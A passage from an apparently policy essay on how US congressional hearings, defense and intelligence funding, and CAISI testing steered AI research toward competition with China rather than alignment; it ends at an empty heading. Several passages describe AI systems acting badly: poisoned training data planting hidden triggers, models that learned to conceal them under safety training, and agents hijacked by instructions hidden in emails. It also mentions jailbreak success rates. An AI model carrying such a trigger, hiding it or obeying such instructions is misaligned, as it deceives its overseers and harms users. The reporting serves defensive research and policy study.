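The House Select Committee on China mainly asks about strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, as its full name indicates. It investigates and holds hearings but cannot send bills to the House floor. On April 16, 2026, it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published the same day, presented findings on chip smuggling, legal chip purchases and the large-scale copying of American models. The committee had already finished its investigation before the witnesses spoke, so their testimony was more useful for publicity and for the next bill than for establishing what had happened.

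The chairman, John Moolenaar, focused on smuggled chips in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), citing a $2.5 billion case that prosecutors had announced the month before. The senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, pressed witnesses on distillation, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many queries. Dmitri Alperovitch (2026), chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, began his statement, "We are in a race".

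Chan accepted less of the committee's account. He wrote that distillation campaigns were serious but could improve a model only so far and did not fully explain how Chinese laboratories had built world-class systems. He listed smuggled chips, overseas computing and more efficient designs among the other likely causes. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, argued instead that Chinese AI rests largely on distillation. He reasoned that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. That inference is weak, because laboratories that read the same published research and work with fewer chips might also trail by a steady margin.

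The two witnesses also differed in how they brought up safety. Chan gave it a separate section just before his conclusion. He described growing dangers from misuse, including cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons, and said that American policy on AI risks was underdeveloped and mostly left to companies. He wrote that both countries should consider common safety protocols and channels for sharing information, because malicious users can combine American and Chinese models. He did not discuss systems that escape human control.

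Mahmood kept to the subject of China, but he asked for several things that people worried about alignment also want. He recommended legal protection for employees who report security weaknesses at AI companies, and minimum security standards for all leading American laboratories. He also wanted $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI had received only $30 million since it was founded and had 20 to 30 full-time employees, by his count, while two policy documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. With more money, he wrote, it could become the first line of defense against China's campaign to overtake America in AI.

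His section on sabotage comes closer still to alignment. Mahmood warned that Chinese agents could corrupt an American model's training data so that it would behave well in tests but serve China's interests once in use. As few as 250 malicious documents had been enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 13 billion parameters, and in some cases training meant to remove such a trigger had taught the model to conceal it. The second finding comes from a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers, who planted the triggers themselves to learn whether deceptive behavior could survive safety training. Mahmood described the same technical danger but attributed it to a foreign intelligence service. The defenses overlap, because a test that detects hidden loyalty to Beijing might also detect a hidden goal that nobody planted. But a security service looking for Chinese interference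 would have little reason to examine a model whose training data was clean.

He also described the file containing a leading model's weights, which is close to the widget Toner had told the USCC not to imagine. A thief who copies the file gets the model's full abilities without paying for the training. Mahmood quoted a security chief at Anthropic who spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file". Toner had been talking about the research field as a whole, where her argument still has force. It applies less well to the weights of the most capable systems, which developers now guard much as she thought a rocket might be guarded.

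Witnesses moved the discussion somewhat away from theft. Quaggin (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that lawmakers and experts had warned about American immigration and research policies that could hold back innovation, the same concern Toner had raised in 2019. The Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group, thought the witnesses had concentrated on more obvious problems than the one the committee's leaders cared about (*In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*). The legislation still addressed theft. The following week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export control bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced.

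In November 2026, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American businesses. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as cases. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. The last of the report's five findings is that Chinese models are growing more capable while their behavior may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The same concern could apply to any advanced model, and many alignment researchers have raised it about American ones.

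### Congressional attention to loss of control

Committees on China would ask about China whatever the rest of Congress did, so their hearings can't show how much attention alignment gets overall. The bipartisan House task force on AI, which reported in December 2024, is a better test because it had a general mandate on AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarizes the 273-page report as guidance and proposals focused on the global race for leadership. This description comes from outside commentators, but it suggests that a narrow jurisdiction is not the only reason official questions turn to competition.

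The best evidence that Congress asks about more than competition with China comes from the Senate. In late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, including one on risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios. He organized them outside the committee system, so they didn't have to fit any committee's jurisdiction, but no committee was responsible for turning what senators heard into a bill. Schumer also appointed Kuiken, formerly his senior national security adviser, to the USCC. Less than a year after the forum on doomsday scenarios, the commission adopted Kuiken's proposal for a race to AGI, so concern about catastrophe and a desire to reach AGI first can exist in much the same political circle.

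In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to an Energy Department program that would test for dangers including loss of control. This is some evidence that officials ask about more than China.

It is harder to say how independent this interest is of the people who supply the research. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has used money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of fellows who work on AI and other technologies in congressional offices and federal agencies. One of its founders, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET. In October 2023, Politico reported on the program and on critics who saw it as a way for a wealthy donor to shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as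 bias, to speculative catastrophes. Some also suspected that rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies from competitors.

The criticism has some merit, because staff members help choose witnesses and draft questions, which shape what a hearing is about. But it can be overstated, since members of Congress hire or accept the fellows, decide what their offices work on and can ignore the advice. If fellows could set the agenda, the China committees would probably have held more hearings on loss of control in 2026. The fellowships mainly make government demand harder to measure, because the same foundation paid for CSET, which answers officials' questions, and for some of the people who help officials write them. A congressional office that asks about catastrophic risk may be passing on a concern that began with the donor.

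Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that AI safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers by September 2026. One example he linked to was a proposal for an AI regulatory agency from Khanna, the congressman who had questioned witnesses about distillation in April. Hedlin's own argument shows how closely AI safety and competition with China have become connected. He wanted the United States to develop safer open-weight models, and warned that it would otherwise give up the global market for them to China.

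Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that incoming chairs have promised investigations into AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and much else. The inquiries into AI companies could well cover loss of control over AI, but no existing committee focuses mainly on it.

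A select panel on AI could take it on. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues recount that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the race for Democratic leader on December 1 to Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

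## What the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments pay for or request

Congress can call researchers to testify, but executive departments can commission studies. The office paying for a study can set its question and deadline and keep the findings private.

### How departments order research

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has the closest tie to its government sponsor. RAND runs three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security, and says all four do only studies and analysis for their sponsors. Federal rules give an FFRDC access to government and company data that ordinary contractors don't see, and in return bar it from competing with those contractors. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it. The Air Force has kept its center at RAND since 1946, and the Army's center dates from 1982.

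The Pentagon's newer contract with RAND's National Defense Research Institute could reach about $985.6 million, GovCon Wire reported, more than twice the ceiling of the 2021 contract. Such totals show little about what research the money pays for. In a disclosure to a House committee, RAND (2022) listed the overall contracts for its four FFRDCs and said only that some of the work under them concerned workforce issues.

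Subjects are chosen study by study. According to RAND's accounts, its contracts specify the work, its stages and its deadline. A researcher who has agreed to assess drone purchases can't switch to alignment halfway through. Researchers have more freedom earlier, while they and officials are still discussing what to study.

Departments also give money to centers with which they have no standing agreement. The Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis was among CNAS's largest donors in the year to September 2023. CNAS also listed smaller sums from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (which deals with weapons of mass destruction), the Office of Net Assessment (which compared the long-term strength of the United States and its rivals) and a European Command program on Russia. The list doesn't link donors to projects, but two of the five Pentagon entries were for the Russia program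 and none named China.

Many requests need no new contract. An FFRDC's sponsor can ask for an answer within days or weeks under the existing one. CSET has no such sponsor, but Toner told ChinaTalk that its analysts seek out the relevant officials, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET also asked officials what data they had and what they would need to enforce the controls. Such conversations require no payment, so funding records understate how much contact researchers have with government.

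### How much money changed hands

Researchers at the Quincy Institute add up the funding that think tanks disclose. The table shows the minimum amounts since 2019 from their Think Tank Funding Tracker, which lists the ten largest recipients for each type of donor.

| Center | US government | Pentagon contractors | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $1,737.5 million | $1.0 million | $18.5 million |
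| CNAS | $4.9 million | $8.1 million | $3.2 million |
| CSIS | Outside the top ten | $6.2 million | $2.2 million |
| CSET | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |

RAND received about 93% of the American government money that went to the top ten think tanks, so any argument that federal money influences think tanks applies mostly to RAND. The *2025 Top 100* (2025) from the trade publication Washington Technology put RAND's federal contract revenue at $262.9 million, of which $171 million (65%) came from defense.

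Private gifts give RAND some independence from government, but in fiscal year 2025 donors restricted about three-quarters of their contributions to particular purposes or periods. One donor accounted for about 68% of the pledges RAND had yet to collect.

The figures for CSIS are probably too low, because it publishes ranges and the Quincy researchers count minimum amounts. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists the American government in the top range, $250,000 and up, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, a profile by a conservative research group, gives more exact but older figures of nearly $3 million in U.S. government grants in 2018 and just over $2 million in 2019. Those grants made up roughly 4% to 7% of CSIS's revenue, which was about $45.5 million in each year.

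Corporate donors matter more to CSIS. General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX each gave at least $250,000, according to CSIS's *Corporations*. Amazon and Qualcomm did too, and they have a more direct interest in rules about AI and chips than most missile makers do.

CNAS received $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, about a tenth of its revenue, which InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* puts at $14.1 million. That's enough to pay several analysts. All these comparisons depend on voluntary disclosure, and only nine of the top 50 think tanks met every transparency test in the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*.

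There is no sign that CSET received significant money from the government or weapons makers, so such money can't explain its early work on China. In 2021, CSET announced that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had raised its support to more than $100 million over five years. That is about $20 million a year, more than CNAS's whole revenue in 2024. If CSET had only followed its donor's interests, it would probably have done more on the risks of advanced AI. But the foundation also wanted CSET to advise the government, and a center that wants officials to listen has to consider the questions they ask. Open Philanthropy may therefore have strengthened the influence of official demand by funding a center that officials didn't have to pay for.

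Officials can also withdraw their cooperation. In 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch. For an analyst whose work depends on talking to military officers, such limits could do more harm than losing a grant.

### What the Pentagon needs

The Pentagon mainly wants to put AI to use. In her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Toner argued that people inside and outside the department thought too much about autonomous weapons. She said the department's most important task was to get its digital infrastructure in order, which meant deciding how to store data, move it between teams and apply it. She compared AI to electricity, which changed armies through communications, transport and supply as well as weapons.

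This kind of adoption creates demand for studies of purchasing, training and organization. RAND's recent national security publications include crosscutting lessons for the Pentagon's drone program, an assessment of a personnel experiment in the civilian acquisition workforce, and a study of how China plans for "total war". Another sets a research agenda on AI's implications for defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

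The Pentagon needs assurance too, because commanders are reluctant to use a system that might fail in combat. The act that created the NSCAI also called for a study of the Pentagon's readiness to adopt AI, which RAND researchers led by Danielle Tarraf carried out in 2019 for the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They concluded that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, particularly in safety-critical systems. The NSCAI made a similar point more than a year later, under the heading of justified confidence.

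In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, the fifth of which addresses something like loss of control. It requires systems to be "governable", meaning that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. The air force officers in the maintenance example would need this ability. However, the principle covers only the department's own systems and gives no method for meeting the requirement when a system resists being switched off.

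For several years this limit meant the Pentagon had little practical reason to commission alignment research on the most advanced models, since it didn't use them. That changed in mid-2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Whether commercial models do what their developers intend now matters to the military too, because it may use them as equipment.

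### What the intelligence agencies need

Intelligence agencies want to know what other countries are building. Much of the evidence on AI is public, in scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and procurement notices, but there is a lot of it, and much is in Chinese. In their joint open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called for better coordination in collecting such material and for new tools to analyze it.

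CSET does this kind of monitoring in public. Its researchers analyzed about 2,800 Chinese military AI contracts, using language models to sort the text. Private companies and universities won most of the contracts, but state-owned enterprises won the largest ones, Toner told ChinaTalk. An intelligence analyst could use these findings to decide which suppliers to watch.

Agencies that collect foreign intelligence would ask about foreign countries whatever the state of alignment research, so their interest in China is weak evidence that anyone chose competition over safety. A model that deceives its developers in San Francisco is outside those agencies' usual work unless a foreign government is involved.

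The intelligence community has nevertheless paid for technical research close to alignment. In 2019 its research-funding agency, IARPA, began a program called TrojAI to detect hidden triggers of the kind Mahmood later warned about. A trigger might be a sticker on a road sign. NIST tested the researchers' detectors on models with and without triggers. IARPA wanted protection against saboteurs, but such detectors may also be useful for alignment.

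### Why officials with secret reports want public ones

Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET's studies of AI in the Pentagon had been valuable to officials because they were public. Internal reports are often classified and hard to share, she said, so a link that officials can pass around is "a game-changer". Her example was a CSET paper on how the military used Project Maven, a program that applies AI to intelligence and targeting, and what talent that required.

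An official can show a classified report only to people with the right clearance and a need to see it. That excludes most company executives, many congressional staff and often the official's colleagues in other offices. The official can use a public study based on open sources to make much the same argument to all of them.

Officials also have a reason to circulate studies that agree with what they already believe, and outsiders can't check the secret evidence behind that belief. A study may then become influential because it suited officials. A public version is probably more useful for research on the Chinese military than for research on alignment, because governments hold many secrets about the Chinese military, while companies hold much of the unpublished evidence about alignment. If so, officials would have found CSET's work on China more useful even if they had cared equally about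 both subjects.

### Whether funding shapes security research

The closest study of the question comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined whether money from organizations with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons had made policy analysis more timid. They counted as interested donors both companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including American allies without nuclear weapons.

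They began with 53 institutes from a 2017 ranking of the world's leading foreign policy and defense think tanks. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked only on corruption, which left 45. They then read the donor lists and annual reports and, by their count, 58% took money from the companies, 91% from the governments and 56% from both. They say all 45 took money from at least one of the two, although those percentages imply about 42. CSIS received between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 such companies in fiscal year 2018, or 3% to 8% of its revenue.

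Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021, because donor lists can't show what effect the money had. Nine were current or former think tank analysts. The other four had managed grants, two for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation.

Direct censorship was rare but did occur. One senior researcher resigned after the director canceled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its support, for what the interviewee believed were political reasons. Self-censorship was more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. One said they avoided topics "all the time" because donors or managers would dislike them.

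The weapons company's grant manager had little interest in the research and hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting the company. A former foreign ministry official who had managed grants said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future grants.

Egeland and Pelopidas thought a third effect, which they call filtering, mattered most. Donors rarely change an analyst's conclusions, but they help decide which subjects get attention and which analysts can make a career of them. One interviewee said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse". An analyst who sincerely supports nuclear deterrence finds work, while someone who wants to study disarmament may not.

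The interviews are better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are. Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed thirteen people, some recommended by other interviewees. This is not a representative sample, and they didn't claim it was. They also had almost no think tanks without such funding for comparison, and usually couldn't trace a donation to a particular project. They said their evidence made the hypothesis plausible but didn't prove it.

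Other research on think tank money has the same weakness, since contractors may give to people who already agree with them. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that arms industry funding was associated with support for policies that would benefit the industry, but did not try to establish causation. An article on nuclear policy in Responsible Statecraft (2021) also acknowledged that its funding data proved nothing about influence.

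The idea of filtering applies most easily to AI research at RAND, where a study of alignment may not happen if no sponsor orders it. But Egeland and Pelopidas also expected a funder's influence to depend on how easily it can withdraw, and one analyst they interviewed felt safer because the main funder could not easily do so. RAND's sponsors have stayed for decades, which may make its researchers freer to deliver bad news, such as the 2019 verdict on AI testing, than analysts who depend on a series of grants.

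The nuclear study fits CSET poorly. In nuclear policy, donors who wanted disarmament had far less money than governments that wanted deterrence. In AI policy, one of the richest donors was a foundation worried about catastrophe, and it paid for most of CSET's work, so filtering by donors should have favored work on alignment. Egeland and Pelopidas suggest that donors with a stake in policy can affect even think tanks they don't fund, by shaping the field. That might describe CSET in 2019, but it is much harder to test because almost any agenda would be consistent with it.

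### When departments asked about catastrophe

In November 2022, the State Department commissioned a $250,000 study of the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government employees on the technology. TIME published the findings on March 11, 2024. Gladstone concluded that the most advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

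Gladstone examined the dangers of weaponization, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and of loss of control. Its staff had spoken with more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. Some of those employees worried that competition, which they described mainly as a race between companies, was pushing their managers to neglect safety.

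The recommendations went further than anything the NSCAI had proposed. Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training any model with more computing power than a limit set by a new federal agency. Companies would need permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. Gladstone also said the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights and should fund alignment research. Gregory Allen, who directed the AI center at CSIS, told TIME that Washington was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. He pointed out that existing policy used computing thresholds to decide which companies had to report more, and did not ban anything.

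The commission is clear evidence that part of the government would pay for research on loss of control, although Gladstone had helped to create that demand. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. Many agreed that the risks were serious but said that some other office was responsible. The brothers eventually reached the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored, and Gladstone won the contract.

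The earlier officials' answers suggest that alignment could have no client even when nobody dismissed it. The bureau could buy a study because AI resembled the dangers it already dealt with. The study cost only about 0.15% of RAND's defense revenue in the 2025 ranking, and it carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views.

Congress made a larger request in December 2022, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had proposed, became law as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of risks that could seriously set back human civilization or end it. These included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and accidental or intentional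 threats from emerging technologies.

The department gave the work to its FFRDC at RAND. Henry Willis and colleagues published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024 and treated AI as one of six hazards. They judged that AI could make several of the others worse, destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly disempower humanity. They were much less certain about AI than about asteroid strikes, whose frequency scientists can estimate from past impacts.

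This case is strong evidence against the idea that a government contract is enough to turn AI research toward China. A security department hired the largest defense-funded think tank, yet the result was a study of threats to everyone. The case also supports part of the claim about demand, because official questions did affect what RAND's researchers worked on. They studied catastrophic risk because a law required their sponsor to find out about it. RAND has since also taken up AGI with other funding.

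The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must prepare policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and assess the progress of adversaries, including China, in pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

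Here Congress put both questions into one mandate. It did not adopt the US-China commission's recommendation, made a year earlier, to tell the Pentagon to race to AGI, but it also didn't ask whether the military should want such a system. The officials on the committee can focus mostly on adoption, China or control and still roughly meet the law's requirements. Much will depend on which of these they ask outside researchers to study.

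### The Commerce Department's tests of Chinese models

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it new duties, including assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", using "alignment" to mean agreement with a party rather than its technical sense of following human intentions.

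CAISI published its first such evaluation that September. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models performed worse, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity, and repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American leadership and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

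Some of the tests were ordinary safety research. In one, testers gave an AI agent a routine task, such as handling email, and hid malicious instructions in the material it read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running leading American models. In another test, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

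Staff had worked on the first method before the office changed its name. In January 2025, they published tests of such hijacking on an agent built with an Anthropic model, in which stronger attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The later comparison with DeepSeek therefore used knowledge gained by attacking an American system. Both results would help a company choose a model. But a large gap between Chinese and American models can make the American ones look safe, when it shows only that they are safer against the attacks CAISI tried.

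CAISI's comparison measured the models' ability, cost, security, censorship and how widely people used them. It did not examine whether any of them pursued goals that their developers hadn't intended, which is the central question of alignment. Mahmood counted 20 to 30 employees at CAISI, so each such evaluation probably took staff time from other work, though nobody outside the office can tell whether that work would have been research on loss of control.

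CAISI also continued to test American systems. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In addition to its request about Communist Party talking points, the Action Plan called for government research on interpretability and on ways to control AI systems.

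## How the race with China became the main official question

By 2025, even the government office that tests AI models for safety had instructions to compare American models with Chinese ones. The claim that official demand pulled research away from alignment depends on officials having brought the question about China to researchers. But officials could have gotten the question from researchers, or from companies with a commercial interest, and the order of events helps narrow down which happened.

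| Year | Governments | Companies and research groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China publishes a national AI plan (July); the White House describes China and Russia as challengers (December) | OpenAI's Sam Altman tells intelligence officials that China has a secret AGI project |
| 2018 | The Pentagon ranks competition between states above terrorism (January); Congress creates the NSCAI (August) | Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warns senators about Chinese competitors (April) |
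| 2019 | The NSCAI holds a public conference (November) | CSET opens (January) |
| 2021 | The NSCAI reports (March) and closes (October) | The NSCAI's leaders open a private successor (October) |
| 2022 | The Biden administration restricts chip exports to China (October) | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) |

### American strategy before AI

Toner thinks the question came from outside AI. She told ChinaTalk that when she started in the field, around 2017, people in AI gave technical reasons why the United States and China weren't in a race. She said national security officials considered these reasons irrelevant because they were preparing to compete with China in general, and AI was a small part of that.

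The strategy documents of the time mostly support her. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) said that China and Russia were challenging American power. It argued that American policy had assumed for two decades that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners, and that this had mostly turned out to be false. It complained of subsidized industries, forced technology transfers and growing militaries. Its case against China would have been much the same without AI, which it mentioned as an emerging technology "critical to economic growth and security", according to C4ISRNET (2018).

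A month later, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) said that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the country's primary security concern. It listed AI third among eight new technologies, between "big data" analytics and autonomy. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, connected this competition to AI during Trump's first term. They wrote that competition between great powers had become the organizing principle of foreign policy, which had led to frequent comparisons with an arms race.

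The content of the two documents is better evidence for Toner's claim than their dates, because both appeared after China's State Council had announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Another piece of better evidence is that Congress had funded a commission to examine security risks from China since 2000.

Her explanation also doesn't account for why Russia got far less attention than China on AI, even though officials named both countries in both strategies. It doesn't explain why AI went from one item among eight to having its own congressional commission in about seven months, either. China's plan probably accounts for much of this, since it gave American officials a stated ambition and a deadline to point to. Russia didn't publish a national AI strategy until 2019.

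Talk of a race was also spreading well beyond government. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a 2018 article by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reported that the phrase "AI arms race" had produced fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. This is a crude measure, and it counts people who disliked the phrase, some of whom worked at the research centers that officials consulted. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August*, a September 2018 commentary, predicted many AI arms races among many countries and called a face-off between the United States and China unlikely. Zwetsloot and Toner both later worked at CSET.

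At the NSCAI's conference in November 2019, China was "on every tongue", according to Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy*. The researchers Axios quoted had reservations about this focus. William Carter of CSIS said that being mean to China was an easy political sell for both parties, while the government was doing little to build up American AI. Marjory Blumenthal of RAND warned against thinking only about what China was doing, because smaller countries and groups could also cause havoc with AI.

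Not all researchers were so cautious. CSIS had joined the defense contractor Booz Allen in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, which described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Still, several of the people who later supplied officials with research on China had begun by questioning the idea of a race, so officials probably did not get the idea from them.

### How companies used the argument

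In May 2026, Transformer published a long article on how the technology industry had promoted the race with China. Much of it comes from a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Coleman Snell, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge.

The earliest case in which a company used the race is about money. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. (Seven years later, the US-China commission recommended an American program under the same name.)

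Companies that sold to the military wanted larger defense budgets. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Other companies wanted less regulation. Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's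 AI Action Plan, and cited the competition as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started a political fund, which raised over $100 million, to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

SB 1047 is the case that bears most directly on alignment, because opponents cited China in arguing against testing the most capable systems. But their effort to stop a law doesn't show that research centers gave up studying alignment.

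*US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, covers the same argument in two other fields, antitrust and privacy. One of its examples comes from a news photograph of the notes Zuckerberg took to a 2018 hearing. In case senators asked about breaking up Facebook, the notes included the reply that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former senior defense officials signed a letter making a similar case against antitrust bills. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

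Officials did not always accept the argument. In a July 2021 executive order, President Biden rejected the idea that the country should tolerate monopolies at home to compete with foreign ones. AI Now itself treats this as a sign that the government had not simply adopted the industry's position.

Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation that also provided CSET's founding grant. The foundation also funds the journalism center where the article's author works. A funder worried about catastrophic risk has some reason to welcome an attack on an argument that companies use against safety laws. However, the article names CSET, RAND and the foundation itself among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. That claim is more credible because it is awkward for the funder.

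In an earlier paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

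A fair amount of evidence supports this. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI, and Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a state program to build AGI would need. Chan's testimony to the House Select Committee supported the same conclusion. But "US-associated actors" could mean officials and researchers as well as executives. Even if American officials have misread China, they may have done so without being influenced by companies.

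The dates also count against the idea that industry started the race. Altman's pitch may have come before the December 2017 strategy, but at least one official didn't believe it. Most of the other cases came later, when officials had already decided to compete with China and companies could use that decision for their own ends. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", a tactic that works only on people who already care about China.

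Not all companies wanted a race with China. In 2018, Dean Garfield, who led the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, called fears of a Chinese lead in AI "grounded in hysteria". The council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has more recently resisted tighter controls on chip exports. In September 2025, Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had described selling advanced chips to China as "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that the most advanced chips should stay controlled but that America gains when the world builds on its technology. The industry doesn't seem to have controlled the argument, since export restrictions closed a huge market to companies such as Nvidia, as the AI Now Institute noted in 2025.

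*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, gives companies a larger role. It describes industry witnesses presenting AI as part of American identity, and senators then taking up the theme. By May 2025, both parties were using this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both telling a Senate hearing that the United States had to beat China, while Sam Altman, a witness, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

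Congress had been asking about China and AI for five years by the time those hearings began, so the hearings can show how companies reinforced the question but not where it came from. The researchers He and Heeks reviewed research on the supposed AI cold war and concluded that state actors and policy pundits had largely driven it. Companies seem to have done more to change what the race was used to justify, which shifted from strengthening the military to not regulating companies.

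### When officials and researchers changed places

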